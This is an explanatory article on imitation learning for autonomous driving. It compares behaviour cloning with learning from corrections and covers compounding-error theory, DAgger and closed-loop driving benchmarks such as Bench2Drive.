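# Imitation Learning and Learning from Corrections in Autonomous Driving

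## What are behaviour cloning and learning from corrections?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from an expert's examples instead of from rules written by hand. Researchers have applied it to driving since the late 1980s. In behaviour cloning, its simplest form, a neural network trains on recordings of driving until its output resembles what the drivers did. Learning from corrections adds a step: the network drives, a person or a program responds to its mistakes, and the network trains again on those responses. Engineers now commonly use the two in sequence, so the disagreement is mostly about how well copying alone can work and whether corrections are worth the resources they require.

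### Policies, experts and demonstrations

Suppose a delivery van blocks half of a car's lane on a two-lane street. The car must keep its lane, move out around the van when the oncoming side is clear, and move back in. The *situation* is what the car observes at any instant: camera images, its own speed, sometimes a laser scan, and usually a navigation instruction such as "straight on". The *action* is either a steering angle with a pedal position or, in most current systems, a short planned path that a simple controller converts into steering and braking. A *policy* is the learned function that turns the situation into the action. In the systems below it is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

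The *expert* is whoever supplies the driving to copy. On real roads, the expert is a person. In a simulator, it is often an *expert program*, a rule-based driver that reads the exact position of every car and pedestrian from the simulator, so it doesn't have to detect them from sensor data. A *demonstration* is a recording of the expert's driving, stored as pairs of situation and action, such as a view of the van and the steering angle at that moment. At ten pairs a second, one pass around the van yields about a hundred pairs.

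*Naturalistic driving data* are recordings of people driving in ordinary traffic, not staged for training. They are plentiful but rather repetitive. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes most real driving as a few simple behaviours plus a long tail of complicated reactions to rare events. For example, a month of commuting might include several parked vans but no swerve around a fallen ladder.

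### Copying: the behaviour cloning loss

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning, the same procedure that trains a network to label photographs. The demonstrations supply N pairs, each with a situation $o_i$ and the expert's action $a_i$. The policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, produces its own action for each situation, and training looks for the parameters that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),\,a_i\big)$$

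where the loss $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action lies from the expert's. This is essentially the form that Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field. For a steering angle, $\ell$ may be the squared difference. If the driver steers four degrees left as the van comes near and the network's output is one degree, the squared error is nine; at three degrees it is one. Other systems use the absolute difference, and networks built on language models, which represent a path as a string of symbols, use a loss on the probability of the correct symbol.

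Every pair counts equally in this average unless engineers reweight the data, so an hour of straight road outweighs the few seconds beside the van. The loss also doesn't measure the consequences of an error. A path half a metre to the left of the driver's has the same error as one half a metre to the right, though one of them may scrape the van. The average covers only situations that the expert reached, so it doesn't depend on where the car would end up after acting on the network's output.

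In return, the method is simple and safe. Nobody has to let a half-trained network drive on a street, and the recordings can come from cars that people are driving anyway. Codevilla and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, typically needs millions of trials or a faithful simulator.

### Correcting: drive, correct, retrain

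A *correction* is any signal from an expert about what the policy should have done in a situation that the policy itself reached. The process usually starts with a cloned policy, which drives in a simulator or on the road with a safety driver. The expert corrects it, and the network then retrains on the corrections, generally mixed with the original demonstrations so that it keeps what it had already learned. One pass through this cycle is a *round*. Suppose the cloned car clears the van but swings back too late and drifts towards the far kerb. A correction shows it how to recover, which the demonstrations may not do because the human drivers never drifted there.

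In the simplest kind of correction, a label, the expert records the right action for each situation while the policy keeps driving. In a takeover, often called an intervention or a disengagement, the driver takes control and steers the car back to safety, and the recording of that recovery becomes training data. A preference ranks two actions in the same situation, such as the driver's path around a van and the policy's own, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse.

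Corrections can also change the driving objective, the quantity that training tries to maximise. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the scenes of past takeovers in a simplified simulator and scores the policy's attempts there. An attempt loses points for straying from the expert's path and another thirty at each step where the car overlaps another vehicle. The policy can then try manoeuvres the expert never showed.

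### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

An *open-loop* test of a driving policy replays a recording and compares the policy's output at each moment with what the driver did. The policy's output does not affect where the recorded car goes. In a *closed-loop* test, the policy's actions move the car and so determine what it encounters next. Open-loop tests are repeatable, need few resources and do not require a simulator. The simplest one computes the cloning loss on recordings that the network has not trained on.

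Open-loop errors predict driving poorly. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 steering networks and let them drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Among the better half, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39. Two of the networks had similar prediction error, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every trip, typically because it mistimed a turn or took it the wrong way. A brief, large mistake in a bend hardly changes an average over hours of driving. When the team added side-camera images to the open-loop test, which gave it views from off the expert's line, the correlation rose to 0.77. This is good evidence that the lack of such situations is a large part of the problem, although the networks controlled only the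 steering and the expert program worked the pedals.

Later work has also found path error to be a poor measure. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the comparison with 82 variants of a newer network on longer routes and found even weaker correlations. They attribute this to uneventful recordings, the crudeness of distance as a measure of safety, and the way small errors grow once the car is driving itself. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that information about the car's own motion, with no view of the road, was enough for top open-loop planning scores on a widely used dataset. Such a policy would drive into the van because it could not see it. In *Lao Siji* (2026), an adaptation of the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, longer training on recordings gave the lowest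 open-loop error among the related variants but added the most failures for which the car was at fault.

Better open-loop measures may exist. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results and found no significant relation between path error and closed-loop score across seven systems. Across eight systems, it found a rank correlation of 0.90 between closed-loop score and a measure that plays the planned path forward for four seconds and penalises collisions and leaving the road. Eight systems is a small sample, however, and Aich and colleagues found a score of the same type less informative on their own variants than an error measure weighted by the network's uncertainty, which itself reached only 0.69. The comparison between cloning and corrections therefore has to rely mainly on closed-loop results.

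### What Bench2Drive measures

Many of those results come from Bench2Drive, a benchmark that Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) built on CARLA. It has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one awkward event drawn from 44 types. The *driving score* is

$$\text{DS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\prod_{j} p_{ij}$$

where $R_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes and each violation $j$ multiplies the result by a penalty factor $p_{ij}$: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.7 for running a red light. A car that covers 90 per cent of a route and runs one red light scores 63, and a second red light brings it down to 44.1. The *success rate* is stricter, since it counts only the routes that the car completes in time without any violation.

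*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that an expert program with full access to the simulator's state scores about 97, and that the test towns overlap with the training towns. The short routes matter more here, because a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 150 metres in eighteen seconds, which leaves small errors little time to build up.

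The benchmark's software can also inflate a policy's score. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that the default controller often discards the network's steering and aims the car at the next point on the route. Without this feature, the driving score of the UniAD network fell from 53.42 to 19.76 on a ten-route subset, while that of another network, VAD, barely changed. A dummy policy that ignored its sensors and followed the route points at a constant five metres per second scored 48.57. A score near 50 is therefore weak evidence that a policy can drive, and small differences between systems tested with different software are unreliable. The scoring rules also vary. The same network, Hydra-NeXt, scores 65.89 when slow driving lowers the driving score and 73.86 when slowness is measured separately.

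### From ALVINN to the systems of 2026

The first well-known system to learn driving by behaviour cloning was ALVINN, a small network at Carnegie Mellon University that steered a converted Chevrolet van. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 artificial road images, and it followed a 400-metre path through the campus woods at half a metre per second (*ALVINN*, 1989). He hoped to train it next on a live human driver, but foresaw that a person who drives well would never show the network how to get back to the middle of the road.

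In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes creating the missing situations artificially. The software shifted each camera image sideways by up to 1.75 metres in either direction, producing fourteen extra views, and recalculated the steering for each. After five minutes of training on a person driving at about four miles an hour, the network could drive the same road, and stretches it had not been trained on, at up to twenty miles an hour. The training set held 200 images at a time, and the program replaced some of them at random to keep drivers' steering mistakes from accumulating.

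Cloning came back in 2016 with much larger networks. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a network on only about 72 hours of driving collected by the chip company NVIDIA. They too relied on artificial recovery. Cameras to the left and right of centre showed the road as if the car had drifted, and the team paired each of these views with steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey the car steered itself about 98 per cent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns between roads. That equals one takeover every five minutes if each lasts six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulator tests.

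By 2026 the standard approach had two stages: imitation, then what Yang and colleagues call post-training, which is further training on other signals. Gao and colleagues cloned an expert program on about 3.1 million frames (215 hours) of simulated driving, then ran rounds of driving, takeover and retraining. Their system reached a Bench2Drive driving score of 89.72, compared with 84.79 for the cloned system it built on. *OPTED* (2026) also begins with cloning, then lets the policy drive in a simulator while a stronger teacher policy supplies the target for each situation it reaches. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) uses reinforcement learning in a closed-loop simulation for the second stage instead of expert corrections, which led to fewer collisions and more completed scenarios.

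Starting with behaviour cloning is common but not necessary. *DriveZero* (2026) trained a teacher policy from random parameters by reinforcement learning alone, using recorded traffic only to set up scenes and destinations. It then distilled the teacher's behaviour into a camera-based policy.

### Three points of comparison

One difference between cloning and corrections is what happens to small errors once the car drives itself. With cloning, a slight drift brings the car into a situation missing from the demonstrations, where its next error is likely to be larger. The mismatch between training and driving situations is called *covariate shift*, and the resulting growth of mistakes is called *compounding error*.

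Behaviour cloning needs one collection of recordings, which can be very large but may already exist, while learning from corrections needs a working policy, an expert's attention and repeated rounds of driving.

Behaviour cloning and learning from corrections are hardest to compare on *outlier actions*, which are far from what drivers usually do in situations that look similar. Some are appropriate, like a swerve around debris, and others are mistakes. The cloning loss has no term that distinguishes the two. An expert correcting the car can often tell them apart, but may also react late or take over when nothing was wrong.

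## Why do small errors grow when a cloned driver is at the wheel?

A cloned network can match the recorded driver almost perfectly in an open-loop test and still leave the road, because in the car its own steering determines what it sees next. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres a second with 85 centimetres of free space on either side, and one slightly wrong output turns it half a degree to the left. It then drifts left by about 13 centimetres every second. Human drivers correct such a drift early, so the recordings contain thousands of views from within 20 centimetres of the usual line and hardly any from 60. After five seconds the cloned car has drifted 65 centimetres, the camera images look unlike its training data, and the network's next output is close to a guess. If the guess is wrong, the car crosses the lane marking a second or two later.

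Small errors grow because of covariate shift. The situations a cloned driver meets on the road match those in its training data only while it copies the demonstrator exactly. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) treats the range of situations in the demonstrations as the fundamental limit on cloning.

### Drift on a real highway

Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017) studied the drift in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, using public recordings of every vehicle on two stretches of Californian highway, 640 metres of US 101 and 500 metres of Interstate 80. Each recording covers 45 minutes at ten frames a second. The traffic ranges from free flow to congestion, so the cars have to merge and react to one another. Each policy received 51 numbers describing the car, its place in the lane, and the distance and relative speed of whatever lay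 in twenty directions around it, and produced an acceleration and a turn rate.

The team trained two neural networks by behavioral cloning, one that used only the current situation and one that also remembered earlier ones. It trained the same two designs by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which the policy drives in a simulator while a second network learns to distinguish the policy's situation-action pairs from those of human drivers. The policy gets more reward when its pairs are harder to distinguish from human ones, so it gets a training signal even in situations that it reached itself and that no expert has labeled. The baselines were a rule-based controller and two simpler statistical models.

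Each model then took the place of a recorded car in 1,000 ten-second scenes, twenty times per scene. For about two seconds, or twenty decisions, the cloned network without memory stayed closer to the real drivers than any other model. After that, its error accumulated and the GAIL policies tracked the drivers better. Only the GAIL policies and the rule-based controller stayed on the road for long stretches. Adding memory to the cloned network helped little.

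The off-road result is stronger evidence than the collision counts, which were also lower for GAIL, because the surrounding cars replayed their recordings and could do little except brake in an emergency. Even the rule-based controller, which should not collide at all, crashed about as often as the better GAIL policy. Randomness can't be the main reason that the cloned cars left the road. Their networks drew actions at random from a range around the preferred one, which adds small errors at every step, but the GAIL policies did the same and stayed on the road.

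Ninety minutes of traffic is very little data by today's standards. More data has shifted the point at which cloned drivers fail, but they still fail. *LEAD* (2025), a study of policies that clone an expert program in simulation, narrowed the gap between learner and expert. It attributed most of the remaining gap to compounding errors and to the policy's inability to recover once off the route. The researchers did not test this diagnosis with closed-loop training, which they left to future work.

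### How large the damage can be: the T²ε bound

In 2010, Ross and Bagnell worked out how much drift can worsen a cloned driver's performance in the worst case. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates the result, which became the standard argument against plain cloning.

Each step of a drive has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the car is outside its lane. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a drive of $T$ decisions under the policy $\pi$, and $J(\pi^*)$ the same for the expert. The per-step error $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the policy departs from the expert at a single step, averaged over the situations the expert meets. A test on held-out recordings estimates $\varepsilon$. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability at step $t$, so that the $\varepsilon_t$ add up to $T\varepsilon$.

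Now let the expert and the cloned policy start from the same place in the same traffic, with the same chance events along the way. As long as the policy matches every action, the two cars remain in identical situations and pay identical costs. Their drives can separate for the first time at step $t$ only if the policy disagrees with the expert in the situation that the expert has reached by then, and the chance of that is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After the separation the recordings guarantee nothing, so the argument assumes the worst: the cloned car pays 1 at step $t$ and at every later step, which makes $T-t+1$ steps, and the expert would have paid nothing. Multiplying the chance by the cost and adding over all steps gives

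$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\ \le\ T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\ =\ T^2\varepsilon .$$

One factor of $T$ counts the opportunities for a first mistake. The other counts the steps over which that mistake can go on costing.

At ten decisions a second, a one-minute drive has $T=600$ steps. Suppose the policy departs from the expert once in a thousand decisions on average, so $\varepsilon=0.001$. If the car recovers from each error after one step, the expected number of bad steps is $T\varepsilon=0.6$. The worst-case bound is $T^2\varepsilon=360$, more than half the drive. Reaching it requires a 60 per cent chance of error at the very first decision and no recovery afterwards. If the risk is instead the same at every step and the car still never recovers, the expected number is about 149, some 250 times as many as when the car recovers after one step. With this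 $\varepsilon$, the bound stops being informative after 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds, because it then exceeds the total number of steps in the drive.

The bound is tight, meaning that cloning does this badly on some problems. Ross and Bagnell constructed one in which the cloned policy's cost is $(1-\varepsilon T)J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$, so with a faultless expert the loss equals the bound. A driving version would be a fork at the start of the route, with demonstrations from the correct branch only. A car that takes the wrong branch has no training data for anything it meets on that branch, and its error on the recordings is the same however it behaves there. Ross and colleagues also cite an example from Kääriäinen (2006), in which a system predicts each item of a sequence using its own previous output as input. The formula for the expected number of mistakes gives about 126 for 600 steps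 and $\varepsilon=0.001$, as one would expect if a wrong output persists until a second slip reverses it.

### Three regimes of covariate shift

Errors usually grow much less in ordinary driving than in the worst case. The derivation assumes that the car never recovers after departing from the expert's behavior, but a one-degree steering error may leave the car within the range of positions that human drivers occupy, where the network has training data and can steer back.

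In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) sorted imitation problems by how much this helps. Their classification depends on whether the policy class (all the functions the network could represent with some setting of its parameters) contains the expert, and whether the expert ever visits the situations the learner reaches.

In the easy regime, the policy class contains the expert, so enough data and training drive $\varepsilon$ towards zero, and little error accumulates even over a long horizon. Spencer and colleagues found that the simulated control tasks commonly used to compare imitation methods were all of this kind, and that plain cloning did very well on them. A good result on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a method will work for driving.

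In the hard regime, the policy class doesn't contain the expert's policy, so some error remains however much data there is, and the learner reaches situations the expert never visits. The $T^2\varepsilon$ growth is then unavoidable unless an expert shows what to do in those situations.

Spencer and colleagues call the case between these two the Goldilocks regime. Some error remains, but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally, so the learner is never in any situation more than $C$ times as often as the expert. The extra cost of cloning is then at most $TCu\varepsilon$ (or $T^2\varepsilon$, if that is smaller), where the recovery cost $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. If the cloned car is near the lane marking at most ten times as often as human drivers are ($C = 10$), and $u$ is 1, the bound for the one-minute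 drive is 6, compared with 0.6 for errors that don't spread and 360 for the worst case.

In this middle regime, a simulator can replace further expert help. The policy drives in simulation, software estimates the ratio of how often the policy is in each situation to how often the expert was, and training weights the matching demonstrations by that ratio. If the policy were near the marking ten times as often as the expert, the few recordings from there would get ten times the weight in the cloning loss. Spencer and colleagues prove that the cost then grows only in proportion to $T\varepsilon$, if the estimated ratios are accurate.

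They suspect that the middle regime is common in practice, but they don't measure it for cars. Driving probably falls partly in the middle regime and partly in the hard one. The policy class rarely contains the expert, because an expert program reads the position of a pedestrian hidden from the cameras behind a van, and a human driver may act on a glance that no sensor recorded. Human recordings include small wobbles within the lane, so minor drift falls in the middle regime. They contain almost no cars with two wheels over the kerb, so that situation falls in the hard regime.

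### When the length of the drive stops mattering

Even when the policy class contains the expert, finite data leave some error, and the classic bound multiplies this error by $T^2$. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that this is too pessimistic by analysing cloning with the log loss. This loss equals $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy assigned to the expert's recorded action. The loss is 0.69 at $p=0.5$ and 4.6 at $p=0.01$, so a policy is penalised heavily for almost ruling out an action that the expert took. Driving networks built on language models already train with this loss.

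For a deterministic expert, one that always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\ \le\ 8B\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrated drives, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class and $B$ is the largest total cost that a drive can incur. The horizon doesn't appear. If a drive costs 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, $B$ is 1 and longer drives need no larger number of demonstrations. If every step can cost 1, then $B=T$ and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$, where the older analysis had $T^2$.

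The improvement comes from analyzing whole drives. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert anywhere in a drive. The expert's and learner's drives are identical up to the first disagreement, so $\rho$ is the same whichever one is driving. The extra cost is at most $B\rho$, and training with log loss on $n$ drives makes $\rho$ roughly $\log|\Pi|/n$. The older analysis used $\log|\Pi|/n$ as the per-step error and then multiplied by $T$, as though each step carried a separate risk. The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound remains correct for a given $\varepsilon$, but the newer analysis changes the estimate of how errors are distributed across drives when a capable learner trains on complete ones.

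Foster and colleagues also prove that in this setting no method can improve on growth in proportion to $T$ for every policy class, even if it can ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. They still expect corrections to help in practice for other reasons, and they construct an example in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but a mistake there is easy to repair at the next step.

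Their experiments agree with the theory where its assumptions hold. When they lengthened the task from 50 to 500 steps for a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, the gap to the expert did not widen. In a toy driving task, where a car on a grid changes lanes to avoid obstacles, the gap grew slightly with the length of the drive. They attribute this to longer tasks needing a more complex network. In every experiment the imitator had the same architecture as the expert, which guarantees that the class of policies it could learn contains the expert's.

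Whether the result applies to road driving depends on whether that guarantee's assumptions hold. One clearly does, because the same parameters serve every step and so the policy class doesn't grow with the length of the drive. The assumption that the class contains the expert usually fails, for the reasons given above. If the best available policy still errs at a typical step, the guarantee for cloning that counts disagreements has the factor $T^2$ again, and Foster and colleagues note that this guarantee is tight. Log loss avoids the $T^2$ factor only if some policy in the class stays close to the expert over whole drives, which is a much stronger requirement.

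Treating the expert as deterministic is reasonable for a program but not for people, who may brake early one day and late the next. When the expert's behavior varies randomly, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$ even if the policy class contains the expert. A lower bound shows that corrections can't remove this growth in general.

### Steering is a continuous action

Foster's analysis also relies on the policy matching the expert's action exactly, most of the time. That makes sense for moves in a board game or words in a sentence, but a steering angle is a real number. A network can always be within a hundredth of a degree of the driver and never produce exactly the same angle. Its per-step error, as defined above, is then 1, and both the old bound and the new one are too loose to be useful. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) made this point in *The Pitfalls of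 Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* and showed that the difficulty is real, not just a weakness of the earlier proofs.

They studied systems that look as harmless as possible. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable, in the sense that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. The learner sees only the expert's drives and doesn't know the equations of motion. It must return a smooth policy, possibly with random noise of a fixed size. They prove that there are systems of this kind in which a learner can make its total error on the expert's own situations as small as some $\eta$, which shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, and yet any such learner has an expected cost in closed loop of at least

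$$c\cdot\min\left(1.05^{\,T}\eta,\ \kappa\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant and the ceiling $\kappa$ depends on how sharply the policy's output may change from one situation to the next. Growth of five per cent a step doubles an error every 14 steps. At ten decisions a second, a deviation of one centimetre would reach ten metres in about 14 seconds. If the system is unstable without control, the factor becomes $2^T$, and no learner that sees only the expert's drives can avoid it.

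In a simplified example, suppose a sideways error $x$ becomes either $1.1x+a$ or $-1.1x+a$ at the next step, where $a$ is the policy's action. The expert always drives at $x=0$, so the recordings are the same in both cases and the policy can't learn from them which one holds. Close to zero, any smooth policy acts roughly like $a=kx$ for some $k$. With $k=-1.1$, the error disappears after one step in the first case but is multiplied by $-2.2$ at every step in the second. No value of $k$ shrinks the error in both cases.

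This toy system is unstable by itself. The full construction, which builds on a pair of two-dimensional systems, is stable. A policy that did nothing would be safe there, but it would fail to imitate the expert. The imitator's own reactions cause the instability. In a simulation of the construction, the closed-loop error of ordinary cloning rose during training while its error on held-out expert data fell, and random actions did better than every learned policy.

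These theorems concern constructed systems, and the figure 1.05 does not describe a real car. Their assumptions of continuous actions and smooth networks fit driving well. The assumption that the learner doesn't know the equations of motion fits less well, because engineers know a good deal about how a car responds to its steering wheel. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a learner who knew the dynamics could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. They also prove that when the expert's own drives are sufficiently spread out, the error of plain cloning grows only in proportion to the horizon, not exponentially. Human drivers don't keep to a single line, and thousands of drivers with different habits provide some of that spread near the middle of the lane, but much less near its edges.

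Networks built on language models choose steering from a list of angles. This makes exact matching possible again, but rounding to the listed angles introduces small errors, which can also grow exponentially.

### Acting in chunks and disturbing the expert

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two changes that prevent this growth without corrections from an expert. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before it takes in a new observation. The policy cannot react to errors between observations, but if the system is stable by itself, disturbances die away during that time, and the policy has fewer occasions to amplify its own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks the closed-loop error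 is at most a constant times the error on the expert's drives, whatever the horizon. The necessary chunk length is modest because it grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants.

Chunking helps only if the policy executes the chunk of actions it predicts. When a simulated robot arm had to hang up a tool, success rose sharply once the arm executed slightly longer stretches of its predictions. Chunking also requires a system that is stable by itself, and it was disastrous on a simulated running body that isn't.

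A car under direct steering control fails this condition because nothing pushes it back to the middle of the lane when the wheel is held still. Policies that output a short planned path for a controller to follow come closer to meeting it because, as with robot arms that receive target positions, the low-level controller supplies the stability. However, a system that plans three seconds ahead but replaces the plan after a tenth of a second gains little by this argument. A system that follows its plan for a full second without checking the road covers 15 metres at 54 kilometres an hour, and a child may step out in that time.

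The other change is to add small random disturbances to the expert's actions during data collection, while recording the actions the expert intended. The expert has to correct the resulting deviations, and the policy learns from these corrections. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error then grows at most in proportion to the horizon, even for systems that are unstable without control, provided that the expert returns to its course after a disturbance and that both the expert and the dynamics are smooth.

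In the guarantee, half of the drives are undisturbed, because with disturbed drives alone the policy never sees the expert's normal line and keeps a residual error. Recording the disturbed action instead of the intended one was catastrophic in the experiments. When done properly, collecting data once worked about as well on the running body as querying the expert again after every round of training, and it was more reliable on a simulated humanoid.

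This is the best theoretical argument against the need for repeated corrections, but the evidence comes from simulated bodies whose expert was another neural network. Randomly nudging the steering of a car in traffic is more dangerous, and small disturbances cover only small deviations. Driving researchers have long used a safer substitute. Pomerleau's shifted images and the side cameras of Bojarski and colleagues show the network a displaced view without displacing the car. *LaWanle* (2026) still lists recovery data, meaning demonstrations that return from a disturbed position, as a standard remedy for compounding errors, alongside training on situations that the policy reaches on its own.

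### Misleading cues

A cloned car can also fail while centred in its lane. Spencer and colleagues describe a car that learns to stop at a yellow light. A human driver considers the timing of the light, the pedestrians and perhaps whether they are already braking. If the network's input includes its previous action, that action predicts the next one better than any other input, because drivers who are braking now are nearly always still braking a tenth of a second later. Once the cloned car brakes by mistake, it keeps braking because it was already braking, and it may never move off.

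The cloning loss barely reflects the problem. If a driver brakes twice in a one-minute drive of 600 decisions, only four decisions differ from the one before, at the start and end of each braking. A policy that always repeated the driver's last recorded action would be right 596 times out of 600, or 99.3 per cent. In closed loop, the same policy would keep repeating its own last action, so a car that set off at a steady speed would never brake. The car's own motion can mislead in a similar way. *LaWanle* notes that the usual open-loop distance errors favour models that extrapolate the car's current motion, which explains how a policy with no view of the road could score so well on them.

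Muller and colleagues noticed this problem with steering in 2006. Kuefler and colleagues found in the highway study that policies came to rely on the previous action at the expense of their other inputs. Replacing the previous action with random noise early in training didn't solve the problem, so they removed that action from the input. But a policy often needs some record of its past actions to drive smoothly.

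De Haan and colleagues argued in 2019 that such failures occur because the network treats a by-product of the driver's decision as its cause, so extra information makes it drive worse. Spencer and colleagues instead attribute the failures to covariate shift. In the cases they examined, the network observes every relevant variable, so no hidden cause distorts the data, and cloning would learn the right rule from unlimited recordings of all possible situations. But the actual recordings contain no examples of a driver who has begun to brake for no reason and then releases the pedal, and the learner encounters that situation only because of its own mistake.

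Spencer and colleagues are right about the mathematics, and their account predicts that an expert's responses would fix wrongful braking as well as drift. An engineer who has only recordings, however, needs a different fix for each. Drift takes the car to places the demonstrations don't cover, and views from the side of the lane help the network steer back. A car that keeps braking wrongly is in a familiar place with a clear road ahead, so shifted camera images don't help it stop braking.

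## How does labelling the learner's own mistakes help?

When a cloned car drifts towards the kerb or keeps braking on a clear road, its training data contains no expert action for the situation it is in. Expert labels recorded while the policy drives fill this gap. The standard procedure is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011 to address the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound.

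### The DAgger algorithm

DAgger starts with an empty dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and any policy $\hat\pi_1$, and repeats five steps for rounds $i=1,\dots,N$:

1. Form a mixed driver $\pi_i=\beta_i\pi^*+(1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$ from the expert $\pi^*$ and the current policy $\hat\pi_i$.
2. Let the mixed driver complete one or more drives of $T$ steps.
3. For every situation on those drives, record the expert's action, even where the car carried out the policy's.
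4. Add the new pairs to $\mathcal{D}$ and keep all the earlier ones.
5. Train the next policy $\hat\pi_{i+1}$ on the whole of $\mathcal{D}$ with an ordinary cloning loss.

After the last round, test all the policies and return the best one.

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, points out that the formula in step 1 is a random switch, although it looks like an average of two steering angles. At each step the car takes the expert's action with probability $\beta_i$ and the policy's action otherwise. If the expert would pass a parked van on the left and the policy would pass it on the right, averaging their actions would steer the car into the van.

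Usually $\beta_1=1$, so the first round is plain behaviour cloning. Afterwards $\beta_i$ may shrink by a fixed factor each round or drop straight to zero. The expert's share of the driving matters mainly at the start, when a poor policy would otherwise fill the dataset with situations that a better one will never meet. The theory requires only that the average of the $\beta_i$ goes to zero. Ross and colleagues found little difference between the two schedules in Super Mario Bros. Mario travelled an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long when $\beta$ was halved each round, and 2,980 when it dropped to zero after the first round. They suspect that the small gap came from early policies that left Mario stuck against an obstacle for many frames, when an occasional action from the expert would have freed him.

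### Two rounds on the lane-keeping car

The car in the earlier example travels at 15 metres a second with 85 centimetres free on either side. The expert drives it for ten minutes at ten pairs a second, giving 6,000 pairs, nearly all from within 20 centimetres of the usual line. Cloning on these pairs produces policy A.

In the first round of corrections, A drives for a minute in a simulator, with $\beta=0$ for simplicity, and drifts left. At 30 centimetres the expert's label is one degree to the right, but A outputs zero and the car follows A. At 60 centimetres the label is two degrees to the right and A's output is close to a guess. The car crosses the marking, and the simulator puts it back in its lane to continue. The minute yields 600 labelled pairs, perhaps 150 of them from more than 40 centimetres off the line. Those 150 are only 2.3 per cent of the 6,600 pairs now in the dataset, but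 hardly any others come from that part of the lane, so a flexible network can fit them without driving worse in the middle.

The resulting policy, B, steers back from 30 centimetres but holds the wheel over for too long. It reaches the middle of the lane pointing to the right, then swings out to 40 centimetres on the other side. Neither set of pairs contains this situation, because the expert never crossed the middle at that angle and policy A never came back to the middle. In the second round, the expert labels it by straightening the wheel earlier. Policy C, trained on 7,200 pairs, returns to the middle and stays there.

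B's mistake could only appear once A's was gone. This is why DAgger alternates between driving and training, and why labelling ten minutes of A's driving would have been less useful than labelling one minute each of A's and B's.

### The uTε bound

The error bound for policies trained on labels of their own mistakes uses the per-step error $\varepsilon$ in situations the policy itself meets, whereas the cloning bound uses the error in the expert's situations.

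Let $\pi_{1:t}$ stand for a drive in which the policy controls the first $t$ steps and the expert controls the rest. Then $\pi_{1:0}$ is the expert alone and $\pi_{1:T}$ is the policy alone, and the difference between their costs is a sum of small changes:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi_{1:t})-J(\pi_{1:t-1})\big].$$

Consider one bracket. In both drives the policy controls the first $t-1$ steps, so both cars are equally likely to be in any given situation at step $t$. There one car takes the policy's action and the other takes the expert's. From step $t+1$ the expert drives both. If the two actions agree, the costs are the same. If they differ, the extra cost is by definition at most the recovery cost $u$. With $\varepsilon_t$ as the chance that they differ,

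$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}u\,\varepsilon_t\ =\ uT\varepsilon .$$

The cloning proof had to assume the worst outcome at every step after the first mistake, but this proof gives each later mistake its own term in the sum. For the one-minute drive with $T=600$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound is 0.6 if $u=1$, 6 if $u=10$, and 360 if $u=600$, which equals the worst case for cloning.

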